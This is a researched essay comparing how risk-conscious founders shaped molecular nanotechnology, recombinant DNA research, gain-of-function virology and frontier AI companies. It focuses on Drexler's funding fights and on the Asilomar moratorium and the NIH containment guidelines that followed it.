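# Do risk-conscious founding communities slow or speed the technologies they warn about?

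## The question and the four communities

Some technologies had early advocates who also warned that the technology could be disastrous. It is not obvious whether such people slow a technology or speed it up. A warning may scare off funders and bring in regulators. It may also draw attention to how powerful the technology would be, or persuade the public that the people in the field are careful. And some people who take the danger seriously conclude that they should build the technology themselves.

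The best-known cases had very different outcomes. In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler popularized the idea of machines that build things molecule by molecule. Since 2001 the US government has budgeted nearly $47 billion for nanotechnology, including the request for 2026, according to the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget*. Hardly any of it seems to have gone to the machines Drexler had in mind. An essay in The New Atlantis, written after 2006, put the amount up to then at zero. Biologists halted some of their own experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms) in 1974, but by 1982 US regulators had approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria. In artificial intelligence, people who said they feared the technology founded DeepMind (now part of Google), OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the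 most capable models in the world.

A *founding community* here means the people who first argue for a technology, do its early work and raise its first money. It is *risk-conscious* if it publicly stresses, early on, that the technology could do grave harm. The founders of nanotechnology, gene splicing and AI all fit this description. A fourth group, virologists who make pathogens more dangerous in order to study pandemics, fits less closely, but it is a useful comparison because governments have repeatedly stopped and restarted its work.

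### Who they were

Drexler had the idea behind molecular nanotechnology as an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1970s. He proposed building products by placing molecules under programmed mechanical control, which he later called molecular manufacturing. According to Keiper's *The Nanotechnology Revolution* (2003), Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* proposed doing this with "assemblers", machines small enough to position atoms. Making a product of useful size would take many millions of assemblers, so they had to be able to copy themselves. If they did so without limit, they might consume all living matter, a disaster that Drexler's circle called grey goo. Also in 1986, Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit meant to prepare society for the technology.

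Nobody has built an assembler. The closest work comes from a Canadian company, CBN Nano Technologies. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on a silicon surface, at four degrees above absolute zero. Between 84 and 97 percent of attempts succeeded, depending on the step, and the largest pattern shown contains 18 carbon atoms. A month later, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) reported that the company could also remove silicon atoms at controlled positions. Drexler's 1992 textbook *Nanosystems* proposed devices that each perform more than a million such operations a second and factories that assemble a kilogram in under three hours.

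The recombinant DNA community was a group of leading molecular biologists around Paul Berg of Stanford. In 1972 Berg's laboratory joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer to DNA from a common gut bacterium. Berg planned to put the combined DNA back into the bacterium but dropped the plan after a colleague objected. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) describes what followed. A method announced in 1973 made it possible, and easy, to combine DNA from any two organisms. In July 1974 a committee under Berg called for a moratorium, a temporary stop to a named class of work. Scientists everywhere kept to it until a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced it with safety guidelines in February 1975. The biologists wanted to use the method to study how genes work, but they warned that it could create new disease organisms. Their standard example was gut bacteria that cause cancer. The dangers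 turned out to be almost non-existent, and Grace notes that by 2015 the guidelines placed few constraints on the research. The technique is now routine, and a large industry uses it to make drugs.

Gain-of-function research broadly means experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties. The dispute is about the small share of these experiments that could make a pathogen deadlier or more transmissible. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who advised the US government on the matter, told Undark (*The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*) that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do such work. Those who do it hope to predict how viruses will evolve and to have vaccines ready. The dispute became public around 2012 over two papers on altering a lethal bird flu so that it might spread among humans. It grew bitter with Covid-19, because many experts accept that a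 laboratory accident might have started the pandemic. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, announced the first explicit US ban on federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported a planned start in mid-November 2026. The ban does not yet cover privately funded work.

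The AI founders are the most recent of the four communities and by far the richest. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general intelligence, and in 2011 Legg named AI as the greatest risk to humanity this century. OpenAI followed in 2015. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* reports that its founders, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, presented it as an alternative to Google DeepMind because they feared that one technology giant would monopolise the most powerful AI systems. In 2021 a group of OpenAI staff left to start Anthropic, which they wanted to be more cautious. All three are now frontier AI companies, meaning that they train the most capable models.

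| Date | Field | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Recombinant DNA | Berg's laboratory joins viral and bacterial DNA, then shelves the next step |
| July 1974 | Recombinant DNA | Berg's committee calls for a moratorium |
| February 1975 | Recombinant DNA | The Asilomar conference ends the moratorium and drafts guidelines |
| 1981 | Nanotechnology | Drexler publishes a first paper on molecular engineering |
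| 1982 | Recombinant DNA | US regulators approve insulin from engineered bacteria |
| 1986 | Nanotechnology | *Engines of Creation* appears; Drexler co-founds the Foresight Institute |
| 2000 | Nanotechnology | Congress approves the National Nanotechnology Initiative, with $422 million to start |
| 2010 | AI | Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman found DeepMind |
| 2012 | Gain-of-function | A US advisory board votes to publish the two bird flu papers |
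| 2014 | Gain-of-function | The US government stops new funding for some influenza and coronavirus studies |
| 2014 | AI | Google buys DeepMind |
| 2015 | AI | Altman, Musk and others found OpenAI |
| 2017 | Gain-of-function | The US government resumes funding, with a special review |
| 2021 | AI | Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic |
| May 2026 | Nanotechnology | CBN Nano Technologies reports placing carbon pairs at chosen sites |
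| July 2026 | Gain-of-function | The US government announces its ban on federal support |

### What "slow" and "speed" can mean

People who argue about whether warnings slow a technology often have different things in mind. One is the date when the technology first works or first goes on sale. Another is funding and staff, which are easier to measure and which many people use as a proxy for the date, although a well-funded field can be stuck. A third is the direction of the work, since a warning can lead researchers to switch to another line of research or to do the same experiments behind better containment. This report uses *redirection* to mean a change in which work people do, or under what safeguards, as distinct from a change in how fast the field moves. The fourth is permission, meaning what the law allows and the public will tolerate. *Legitimation* is the process by which visible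 caution earns a field public trust, funding or freedom from regulation.

These can move in opposite directions at once. Suppose twenty laboratories are working on a new type of reactor, and its inventors announce that one version could melt down. All twenty laboratories stop for a year to write safety rules. The publicity brings in ten more laboratories, which increases the number of people working on the reactor. The rules forbid the riskiest version, so half the laboratories switch to another design. Meanwhile, the inventors' conduct persuades a legislature to drop a proposed five-year ban.

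Whether the pause delayed the reactor depends on how likely the bill was to pass. If it had no chance, the pause delayed the reactor by a year, minus any time the new laboratories saved. If it had a probability *p* of passing, the expected delay was 5*p* years without the pause and one year with it. The pause therefore brings the expected arrival date forward whenever *p* is above one in five, even though it looks like a slowdown if only the idle year is counted.

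By Grace's account, the 1974 moratorium held up three types of experiment, but it also won the biologists public trust, and the new federal controls that many of them expected never came. In nanotechnology, funding grew enormously as the work moved away from assemblers. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that looked into the field in the mid-2010s, reported more than $1.5 billion for nanotechnology in the 2015 federal budget but found no focused research effort on Drexler's proposal. The Foresight Institute's revenue for 2013 was $814,135. Outside the United States, however, the nextbigfuture blog post *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers* reports a $40 million agreement between the Canadian government and CBN Nano Technologies.

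### What the founders were afraid of

"Fear of a technology" covers at least three fears, and they recommend different things.

Grey goo and a cancer-causing bacterium escaping down a laboratory drain are both accidents. Someone who fears accidents has a reason to go slowly, or to stop until containment is good enough. The Asilomar organisers deliberately limited the discussion to accidents and left military uses off the agenda.

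Fear of a rival is different, because the technology may work as intended and the worry is who owns it. OpenAI's founders had this fear about Google and soon about one another. Axios reports that in 2017 OpenAI executives feared that Musk "could become a dictator". People with this fear can push for an agreement that binds everyone, but if none is in sight, the same fear is a reason to build the technology first.

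The remaining fear is of a natural threat that the technology is supposed to avert. If the next pandemic is already evolving in birds, then every year without the research leads to more deaths, and caution about the research looks reckless.

A community can hold several of these fears at once, and the mix can change. Drexler later dismissed grey goo as an "obsolete distraction" in Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*, but insisted that advanced nanotechnology still raised serious concerns. The people in the field whom Open Philanthropy later interviewed talked mostly about weapons that a small factory could make cheaply and about an arms race between states.

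Gain-of-function researchers mostly stressed the natural threat. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, whose laboratory produced some of the disputed bird flu work, defended it by arguing that it had already shown why countries should stockpile vaccines. The warnings about the research itself came largely from other scientists. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, argued in 2014 that each such study carries a small but real risk of starting a pandemic, and he helped organise a call for a formal assessment of risks and benefits that hundreds of scientists signed. Undark reports that a rival statement expressing confidence in existing safety standards also drew hundreds of signatures. This case can show how long a pause delays research, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when founders warn about their own work, because the warnings came more from scientists in neighbouring fields.

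### Compared with what?

The success of recombinant DNA after its moratorium does not by itself show that the moratorium helped, because a method that could combine the DNA of any two organisms might have flourished under any policy short of a ban. Similarly, the slow progress towards assemblers does not show that talk of grey goo caused the delay. Richard Jones, a physicist who has criticised Drexler's proposals, told Open Philanthropy that progress has been slow mainly because the science is hard. Drexler blamed a lack of agreement on whether assemblers are feasible and how to develop them. If Jones is right, the field would be roughly where it is now even if nobody had mentioned grey goo.

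Every claim that a warning slowed or sped up a technology is therefore a comparison with a *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the warning, or without the community that gave it. These two comparisons can give opposite answers.

If Drexler had written the same book and described the assembler but never warned of grey goo, molecular manufacturing might have done better. Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, argues that the coalition seeking federal money feared that public concern about dangers would interfere with its funding, and so tried to define the field in a way that excluded molecular manufacturing. Without Drexler and his circle, though, the federal programme might have been smaller or later, since the Foresight Institute credits Drexler's vision with helping to launch the worldwide surge in nanotechnology spending. Both claims come from interested parties, but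 they are compatible. If both are true, the same people held back the technology they cared about and helped advance a neighbouring one.

For the AI companies, the two comparisons are hard even to separate. Fear of what a monopolist would do with AI was one reason for founding OpenAI, so without that fear the company might not have existed. The answer then depends on who else would have done the work, and when.

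Five views of what early warnings do run through the literature on these cases:

- Warnings cost a field its funding, because talk of catastrophe makes the technology look dangerous or fantastical and sponsors keep their distance.
- Warnings win permission to proceed, because a field that polices itself in public earns trust and heads off harsher rules.
- Fear brings in builders and money, because people who expect a technology to be both powerful and dangerous want it in hands they trust, often their own.
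- Cautious builders change how they and others do the work, through safeguards and the choice of projects, more than they change when the technology arrives.
- Warnings make little difference to the pace, because the difficulty of the science and the rivalry between companies and states settle it whatever the founders say.

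## The view that warnings cost a field its funding: molecular nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology is the best case for the view that founders' warnings can drive away their own sponsors. Governments spent billions on nanotechnology, but hardly any of it went to developing the machines Drexler had described. He and his allies attributed this largely to fear. They said the scientists who won the money worried that talk of runaway machines would turn the public against the whole field, so those scientists told everyone that such machines were impossible.

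### Why Drexler wrote about the dangers

Much of *Engines of Creation* is about what assemblers could do for people. In a passage Keiper retells, assemblers in a vat build a large rocket engine in less than a day, with almost no human help, from plans stored on a single "seed". Drexler also expected nanomachines to cure diseases and repair ageing cells. But the book also has a chapter called "Engines of Destruction". Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, quotes the book's warning that self-copying assemblers and thinking machines are "basic threats to people and to life on Earth".

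Drexler told Times Higher Education in 2004 that he had sketched a worst case because he feared the public would be so taken with the benefits, such as a cure for cancer, that it would ignore the downsides. He still thought that leaving out the worst case would have been irresponsible.

Drexler believed that the technology was coming whatever anyone did, and that society should prepare for it rather than try to stop it. In 2003 he wrote that he had argued from the beginning that the potential for abuse made vigorous research by the United States and its allies imperative. So the warning was partly an argument for funding. Later that year he put it more bluntly, comparing a failure to develop molecular manufacturing to unilateral disarmament.

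The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded with Christine Peterson, had the same double purpose. It described its goal as guiding emerging technologies to improve the human condition, and it published guidelines for developing molecular nanotechnology safely. The historian Patrick McCray saw mainly the promotional side, calling the institute a group devoted to promoting the benefits of nanotechnology in *Will Small be Beautiful?* (2005).

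### How the money went elsewhere

In June 1992 Drexler told a Senate subcommittee led by Al Gore that controlling matter molecule by molecule could become the basis of cleaner, more efficient manufacturing, and Gore was enthusiastic. McCray, who does not share Drexler's expectations, concludes that Drexler and his colleagues brought nanotechnology to policymakers' attention and so prepared the way for government support of more conventional research. Other people also found Drexler's promises useful. In April 1998 the presidential science adviser Neal Lane told Congress about manufactured objects that could repair themselves, an idea McCray traces directly to Drexler's writings.

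The people who designed the federal programme had different research in mind, however. Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation, had helped set up a small programme on making nano-sized particles. From the mid-1990s he tried to rid nanotechnology of exaggerated claims and win national funding for the rest. President Clinton announced the result, the National Nanotechnology Initiative, in January 2000. One of its planning documents had described the essence of nanotechnology as building large structures atom by atom. But *Nanotechnology's spring* (Works in Progress, 2022) reports that the initiative then adopted a definition that covered the understanding and control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), so that even ultrafine powders for coatings counted as nanotechnology.

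Three months after Clinton's announcement, *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. Joy singled out self-replicating assemblers as a threat to humanity and urged a moratorium on research. The essay was more awkward for the people asking Congress for money because Joy was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. It made grey goo notorious, and in 2002 Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* spread similar fears to a wider public.

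The best known of them was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. He told Drexler in 2003 that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his own journey in nanotechnology. But in September 2001 he had argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers of the kind Drexler imagined could not work. Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?* attributes his position to Joy's essay, which threatened government funding, and says Smalley tried to remove that threat by denying that the machines were possible.

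Evidence from people outside Drexler's circle supports this. Baum, who introduced a published exchange of letters between Drexler and Smalley in December 2003, wrote that Smalley's objections went "beyond the scientific" and that Smalley believed speculation about dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. Smalley's last letter supports Baum's account. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. He had just spoken to about 700 school students near Houston and read 30 of their essays. Almost half of the writers assumed that self-copying nanobots could exist, and most were very anxious about the future.

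Meanwhile, US government spending on nanotechnology kept growing. It was $115 million in 1997. Roco's committee asked for $495 million for 2001, nearly double the previous year's figure, and by 2004 federal agencies were awarding almost $1 billion a year. The Foresight Institute's *A brief history of nanotechnology* quotes a later essay in which McCray estimated that the total would be close to $25 billion by the end of Barack Obama's presidency.

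The Foresight Institute said that no money went directly to molecular manufacturing in the early years. It also found that none of the two dozen presentations at the initiative's 2003 conference were on the subject. Drexler complained that students who wanted to do such research could not find sponsors, and that laboratories and start-ups with the same goal had to hide it. Rawstern (2003) collected his statement, along with others from both sides, in *Omission in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*. If he was right about the hiding, somewhat more work was being done than the budget lines suggest.

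Funding was slightly more than "nil." *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a federal project at the company Zyvex to develop prototype assemblers, first at microscopic scale and then smaller. A study for NASA's Institute for Advanced Concepts, reported by the Foresight Institute, found no roadblock to extending self-replicating machines down to the nanoscale. These projects were small, but they used the terms "assembler" and "self-replicating," which are supposed to have scared officials away.

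The figures also limit how much funding the warnings could have cost molecular manufacturing. The federal work that McCray describes from before 2000 was mostly conventional too, such as Roco's research on particles and a fabrication facility at Cornell, so the field seems to have missed out on a share of the new money rather than lost a budget it already had.

### The deleted study

In late 2003 Congress passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorized about $3.7 billion over four years. The version that first passed the House had also ordered a study to judge the technical merits of molecular manufacturing and, if possible, lay out a timeline and research agenda. Adam Keiper wrote in The New Atlantis in 2004 that the study could have settled whether to take Drexler's ideas seriously or ignore them.

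The final act instead called for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible. In self-assembly, molecules form a structure through their attraction to one another, without a machine placing them. Chemists could already do this, and Paul Holister, editor of the industry newsletter *TNT Weekly*, compared the study to investigating whether a sharp knife could sharpen a stick.

Holister at first thought the wording was a mistake by politicians who confused assemblers with self-assembly. Howard Lovy, a journalist who covered the industry, insisted in NanoBot's *Nano's got a brand-new bag* (2003) that the language was "no error" and that people who understood nanotechnology had checked it carefully. Holister soon came to agree.

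Suspicion fell on the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group for companies in mainstream nanotechnology, and its officials gave inconsistent accounts. In its newsletter, the alliance noted with evident pleasure that the bill, unlike earlier drafts, did not include an elaborate feasibility study of "Drexler style molecular manufacturing". Its head, Mark Modzelewski, told *U.S. News & World Report* that neither legitimate scientists nor, ultimately, Congress had any interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". He also published an article that mocked the idea that a "devious cabal" had removed molecular manufacturing from the bill.

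But Nathan Tinker, the alliance's executive vice president, confirmed to Lovy that its leaders had told Senator John McCain's staff that the section on molecular manufacturing and self-replicating machines was troublesome. According to Lovy's *Nano re-created in business's image; is this the best of all futures?* (Semiconductor Digest, 2004), Tinker explained that the alliance wanted the government to concentrate on areas with fairly clear market potential in the next 15 years or so, where its investment would earn a better return. People had been talking of spending $5 million on the study, and Tinker doubted that it would produce more than a compilation of Drexler's writings and conference papers, "a lot of information about things that haven't been done".

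Five million dollars is less than a seventh of 1 percent of what the act authorized, so the alliance can hardly have been worried about the cost of the study. But a favourable verdict would have come with a research agenda, which would have become a claim on later budgets, and it would have kept self-replicating machines in the news. The alliance may have been protecting its members' grants, or it may have feared a public scare. Tinker's account fits the first motive better, although a lobbyist who feared a scare would have had good reason not to mention it.

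It is also unclear how much Drexler's supporters lost. They lost a study devoted to their proposal, but the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, considered molecular manufacturing in a 2006 review. The damage to Drexler's standing is harder to measure. Citing a single unnamed source, Lovy reported in NanoBot's *National Nanotechnology 'Disarmament' Initiative* (March 2004) that an official of the federal initiative had tried and failed to have Drexler uninvited from a university conference on how people imagine nanotechnology.

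### Drexler's correction

In June 2004, about six months after the act became law, Drexler and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology published "Safe exponential manufacturing". Its main point was that molecular manufacturing does not need machines that copy themselves. In a factory the size of a desktop printer, nanoscale tools could make small parts, and larger tools would join these into bigger parts until the product was finished. The factory could also make the parts for another factory, so production could still grow very fast. But a machine taken out of the factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket, according to Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004).

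Phoenix and Drexler wrote that a runaway replicator, or "grey goo", was possible but would be very hard to build, and that there was little incentive to do so. They wrote that governments should prohibit it anyway. They considered weapons a bigger problem, because weapons would be easier to build and would attract more investment.

The coverage left out much of this. The Institute of Physics, which published the paper, announced that a nanotechnology pioneer had slain "grey goo" myths, and the BBC's headline was "Nanotech guru turns back on 'goo'". The *Sydney Morning Herald* reported Drexler as saying that there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology and then, two sentences later, that weapons were a far more serious danger than goo. Drexler remarked that people had called him both a proponent and an opponent of nanotechnology, and that here he was both in one paragraph.

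When asked what he would do differently, Drexler did not say he would have withheld the warning. He said he would have chosen a duller name than "grey goo" and started talking about desktop factories sooner. He had described such factories in *Nanosystems* in 1992, but the public went on picturing swarms. On this account, a memorable phrase and a biological image caused more of the trouble than the decision to discuss risks.

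There is little sign that the correction helped the field, which is weak evidence that fear of grey goo was not the main obstacle. Open Philanthropy still found no focused research effort on Drexler's proposal in the mid-2010s, and it was around 2016 that the Foresight Institute could point to a US Department of Energy office promoting atomically precise manufacturing. The evidence is weak because the correction reached the public in garbled form, and by then leading scientists had spent years telling people that the idea was impossible.

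### Was it fear?

In the abstract of his 2004 article "Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding", Drexler says that the coalition behind the federal money feared for its funding, but also that it misunderstood the basis of the original vision and distrusted its promise. Others add that the coalition's members were competing for the same grants. Keeping quiet about grey goo could have helped Drexler's cause if the coalition feared public alarm, but it would have changed little if the members disliked speculation or wanted the grants for themselves.

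The fear is well documented. Smalley's letters and Baum's remark are evidence of it, and McCray reports that advocates of the initiative saw the danger that critics like Joy posed. At a Senate hearing in May 2000, the month after Joy's essay, the chairman brought up the "hysteria and fear" around genetically modified food, and it was easy to imagine nanotechnology provoking the same reaction. Glenn Reynolds, a law professor and an ally of Drexler, thought that companies found advanced nanotechnology too "spooky" and wanted people to get used to products like stain-resistant trousers first.

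Their fears did not come true, at least in Congress. McCray found no direct evidence that Joy's concerns influenced the congressional debate in the summer of 2000, and the initiative got its money that year. In 2003, according to an American Institute of Physics bulletin, several House members cited the unintended effects of nuclear power, the pesticide DDT and cloning, and asked for stronger provisions on identifying and reducing harm. The House passed the bill. Holister noted that the act avoided the question of whether basic molecular machinery was feasible, yet treated as serious the risk that self-replicating nanobots might get loose. If the alliance was trying to keep frightening subjects out of the law, it only partly succeeded.

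Dislike of speculation goes back further. By 1991 the journal *Science* was already describing Drexler as scorned by fellow scientists. One critic talked of "nanoreligion", and the chemist David Jones, reviewing a book about Drexler's movement, compared nanotechnology to an exhibit in a freak show. Other critics were concerned about credibility, complaining that enthusiasts were squandering the political and social capital that working scientists had built up. In written testimony to Congress in 1999, Smalley called Drexler's version of nanotechnology "just a dream" that would always remain a fantasy.

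That testimony counts against the Foresight Institute's version of events, in which Joy's essay came first and Smalley's denial followed. Joy may well have made Smalley angrier and more insistent, but Smalley had already made up his mind. Roco had also presented his plan for a broad programme to the White House in March 1999, before the essay appeared. The essay can still explain why the disagreement became so bitter after 2000.

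The insults of 2003 and 2004 are weak evidence of whether the industry scorned Drexler's ideas as speculation or feared they would alarm the public. Modzelewski wrote to Reynolds about "delusional fantasies" and called Drexler's writings comic relief, which looks like contempt for speculation. But an industry afraid of a scare might well use ridicule to calm the public, as Drexler had accused Smalley of trying to do with false claims of impossibility.

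J. Storrs Hall is the main source on the competition over grants. He is an engineer who designed nanomachines and later wrote *Where Is My Flying Car?*, a book about why technological progress slowed after the 1970s. According to the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, Clinton's money started a fight among academics in which materials scientists renamed their work nanotechnology, ruined the reputation of the people who had used the word first, and took all the funding. Hall thinks central funding generally causes such conflicts because it helps "cadres, cliques, and the politically skilled" take over a field. He calls this the Machiavelli Effect, after Machiavelli's remark that an innovator's enemies are those who did well under the old conditions.

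The change of definition fits Hall's account well, and so does Tinker's talk of returns on investment. Drexler made a similar complaint in an open letter to the US president, writing that interest in fashionable fields such as biotechnology and materials had "diverted resources into short-term efforts". Hall is an interested party, however. He is a former president of the Foresight Institute, according to an author note in The Portobello Bookshop's *J Storrs Hall*, and he is explaining why his own side lost. Some of the same facts also have a simpler explanation. Materials scientists had results to show and could spend a grant at once, while nobody knew how to build an assembler. An official who wanted results within a few years might have funded the materials scientists even if they had never criticized Drexler.

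Readers sometimes cite Hall for the view that fear held nanotechnology back. Technology Liberation Front's *The Most Important Technology Policy Book of the Past Quarter Century* (2022) lists nanotechnology, transport and energy among the sectors that Hall thinks were held back by anti-technological thinking and overregulation. That may describe his thesis about nuclear power, but he explains nanotechnology differently. Works in Progress presents the grey goo story and the Machiavelli Effect as rival explanations, which seems right. If Hall is correct, the promise of nanotechnology attracted the money and the money attracted the competitors, and this would have happened even if *Engines of Creation* had left out its chapter on destruction.

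In Hall's account, the warnings played a smaller part. Scientists who wanted to push Drexler's group out needed a reason that politicians would accept, and grey goo made the group look dangerous as well as fanciful. This may have made the exclusion quicker or more complete. But calling the group's ideas "science fiction" also gave them a usable reason, and Drexler's critics had been doing that for about a decade before most people had heard of grey goo.

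## The view that warnings win permission to proceed: recombinant DNA

The biologists who worked with recombinant DNA warned about it as publicly as Drexler warned about assemblers, but they kept their funding. They also drafted the first version of their own safety rules, and Congress never passed a law to regulate them. A common explanation is that their public caution, which included a seven-month pause in some experiments, won them decades of relative freedom.

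### The letter

Robert Pollack, the colleague whose objection led Berg to drop his virus experiment, taught a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, in June 1971. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Berg's laboratory, told the class that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Pollack telephoned Berg and insisted that the work stop. Berg saw no real danger at first, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), but he suspended the experiment that winter.

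Berg and others then held a small meeting at Asilomar in January 1973, mainly about tumour viruses. Francis Black of Yale said that five or ten deaths might be justified by the number of lives that cancer research would save. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, found the deaths harder to accept, because the victims might have nothing to do with the work or the fame it brought. The exchange appears in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by a former director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research.

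The method that made gene splicing easy became widely known that June, when Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, described it at a conference. "Well, now we can put together any DNAs we want to," one listener remarked. The chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, set aside half an hour the next morning to discuss the dangers. Many participants had already left, so the chairs consulted everyone afterwards. Participants strongly supported sending their first warning, a letter to the National Academy of Sciences, but only a slim majority wanted to publish it (Peterson 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*).

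The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee. By then other laboratories were asking for plasmids, the small rings of DNA that can carry new genes into bacteria. Time's *Doomsday* reports that some of their scientists were planning the same tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up. Berg recalled being "really shocked" by this.

On 26 July 1974, the committee published its letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), in *Science*. The committee asked scientists throughout the world to put off experiments that would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already carry, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. It did not ask anyone to stop joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids, but said that such experiments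 "should not be undertaken lightly". It also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975. The committee admitted that it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the resulting pause the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. According to Peterson, a company that sold the necessary enzymes enclosed a printed notice that customers must not use them for the deferred experiments. In Britain, where two people had died in 1973 after smallpox escaped from a London laboratory, the Medical Research Council in effect banned all the experiments the letter mentioned.

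### The meeting at Asilomar

About 150 people met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. They included 16 journalists, who had agreed to stay to the end and send nothing to their editors until then.

The scientists disagreed sharply. On the second day Watson, who had signed the letter, called for ending the moratorium without the detailed restrictions one working group had proposed. Singer immediately asked him what had changed in six months. Berg later recalled that the debate turned when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and setting stricter safeguards for the riskier ones. People no longer had to choose between allowing everything and banning everything. Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, promoted a second idea, breeding bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside the laboratory.

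Lawyers spoke on the third day, and Roger Dworkin of Indiana University told the scientists that courts could hold them liable for harm and that the secretary of labor might gain authority over their laboratories. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to unite and show that they could finish what they had begun. So fear of outside control was influencing their decisions well before any bill reached Congress.

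The organisers stayed up that night writing a statement. The next morning the participants voted overwhelmingly that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over". Four or five people voted against the full statement, including Watson and Stanley Cohen of Stanford, who had worked with Boyer on the new method. The published version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), recommended that containment match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Berg and his colleagues expected to start with strict standards and relax them if the dangers proved smaller than they feared.

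### How the guidelines worked

The NIH took 16 months to turn the Asilomar statement into detailed rules. Many people saw an early draft as weaker than Asilomar's recommendations, and 48 biologists signed a letter of protest. The advisory committee tightened the draft. When the guidelines came out on 23 June 1976, NIH (1976) announced that they set stricter conditions for research than Asilomar had recommended.

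According to *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977), the rules forbade some experiments altogether, such as transferring the gene for botulinum toxin or releasing an altered organism into the environment. For all other experiments, researchers had to meet one standard for the laboratory and another for the organisms in it.

The laboratory standards ran from P1 to P4. P1 meant ordinary good practice in a microbiology laboratory. P2 and P3 added special procedures and equipment, including safety cabinets and lower air pressure than in the rest of the building, so that air would leak in rather than out. P4 meant an isolated facility built for maximum containment.

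The biological standards ran from EK1 to EK3. Most researchers used K12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not usually settle in the human bowel. K12 with a standard plasmid or virus counted as EK1. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the bacterium or the carrier DNA, for instance by making the bacterium sensitive to bile salts. They also had to show in laboratory tests that the inserted DNA would almost never survive outside the lab. EK3 required further tests in animals.

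The strictest requirements applied to "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers broke up all of an organism's DNA and put the mixture of fragments into bacteria. Nobody knew what was in the mixture, and animal tissue might contain hidden viruses. DNA from humans' close relatives caused the most concern because any viruses in it were the most likely to infect people.

| Source of the DNA in a shotgun experiment | Containment required |
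|---|---|
| Humans and other primates | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Other mammals, and birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates, such as frogs | P2 with EK2 |
| Plants | P2 with EK1 |
| The least hazardous bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

Suppose a biologist wanted to study one chicken gene. If she started with a mixture of all the chicken's DNA, she needed a P3 laboratory and an EK2 system. By January 1977 the NIH had certified only a few EK2 systems, including one weakened strain with either of two plasmids. If she first purified the gene until it made up at least 99 percent of her sample by weight, and had evidence that the sample contained no harmful genes, she could drop one step on either scale, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. Once she had grown a colony of bacteria that all carried the gene, and had shown rigorously that it was harmless,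 she could continue at P2 with EK1.

The scheme therefore gave researchers a reason to learn what they were handling, because knowing more made their work cheaper. The scheme was hardest on people who wanted to search through human DNA. Nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system for approval, so these researchers needed a P4 laboratory, and very few existed.

Enforcement depended mostly on the scientists. The lead researcher estimated the hazard, a committee at the university certified the facilities, and NIH reviewers checked both when they considered the grant application. The NIH had no legal power to regulate anyone, but it could attach conditions to its money. At first the guidelines bound only research it funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982), and other federal agencies later adopted them for their own grants. Privately funded companies could ignore them, although the Food and Drug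 Administration was told to approve only products whose makers had followed them.

### Cambridge and Congress

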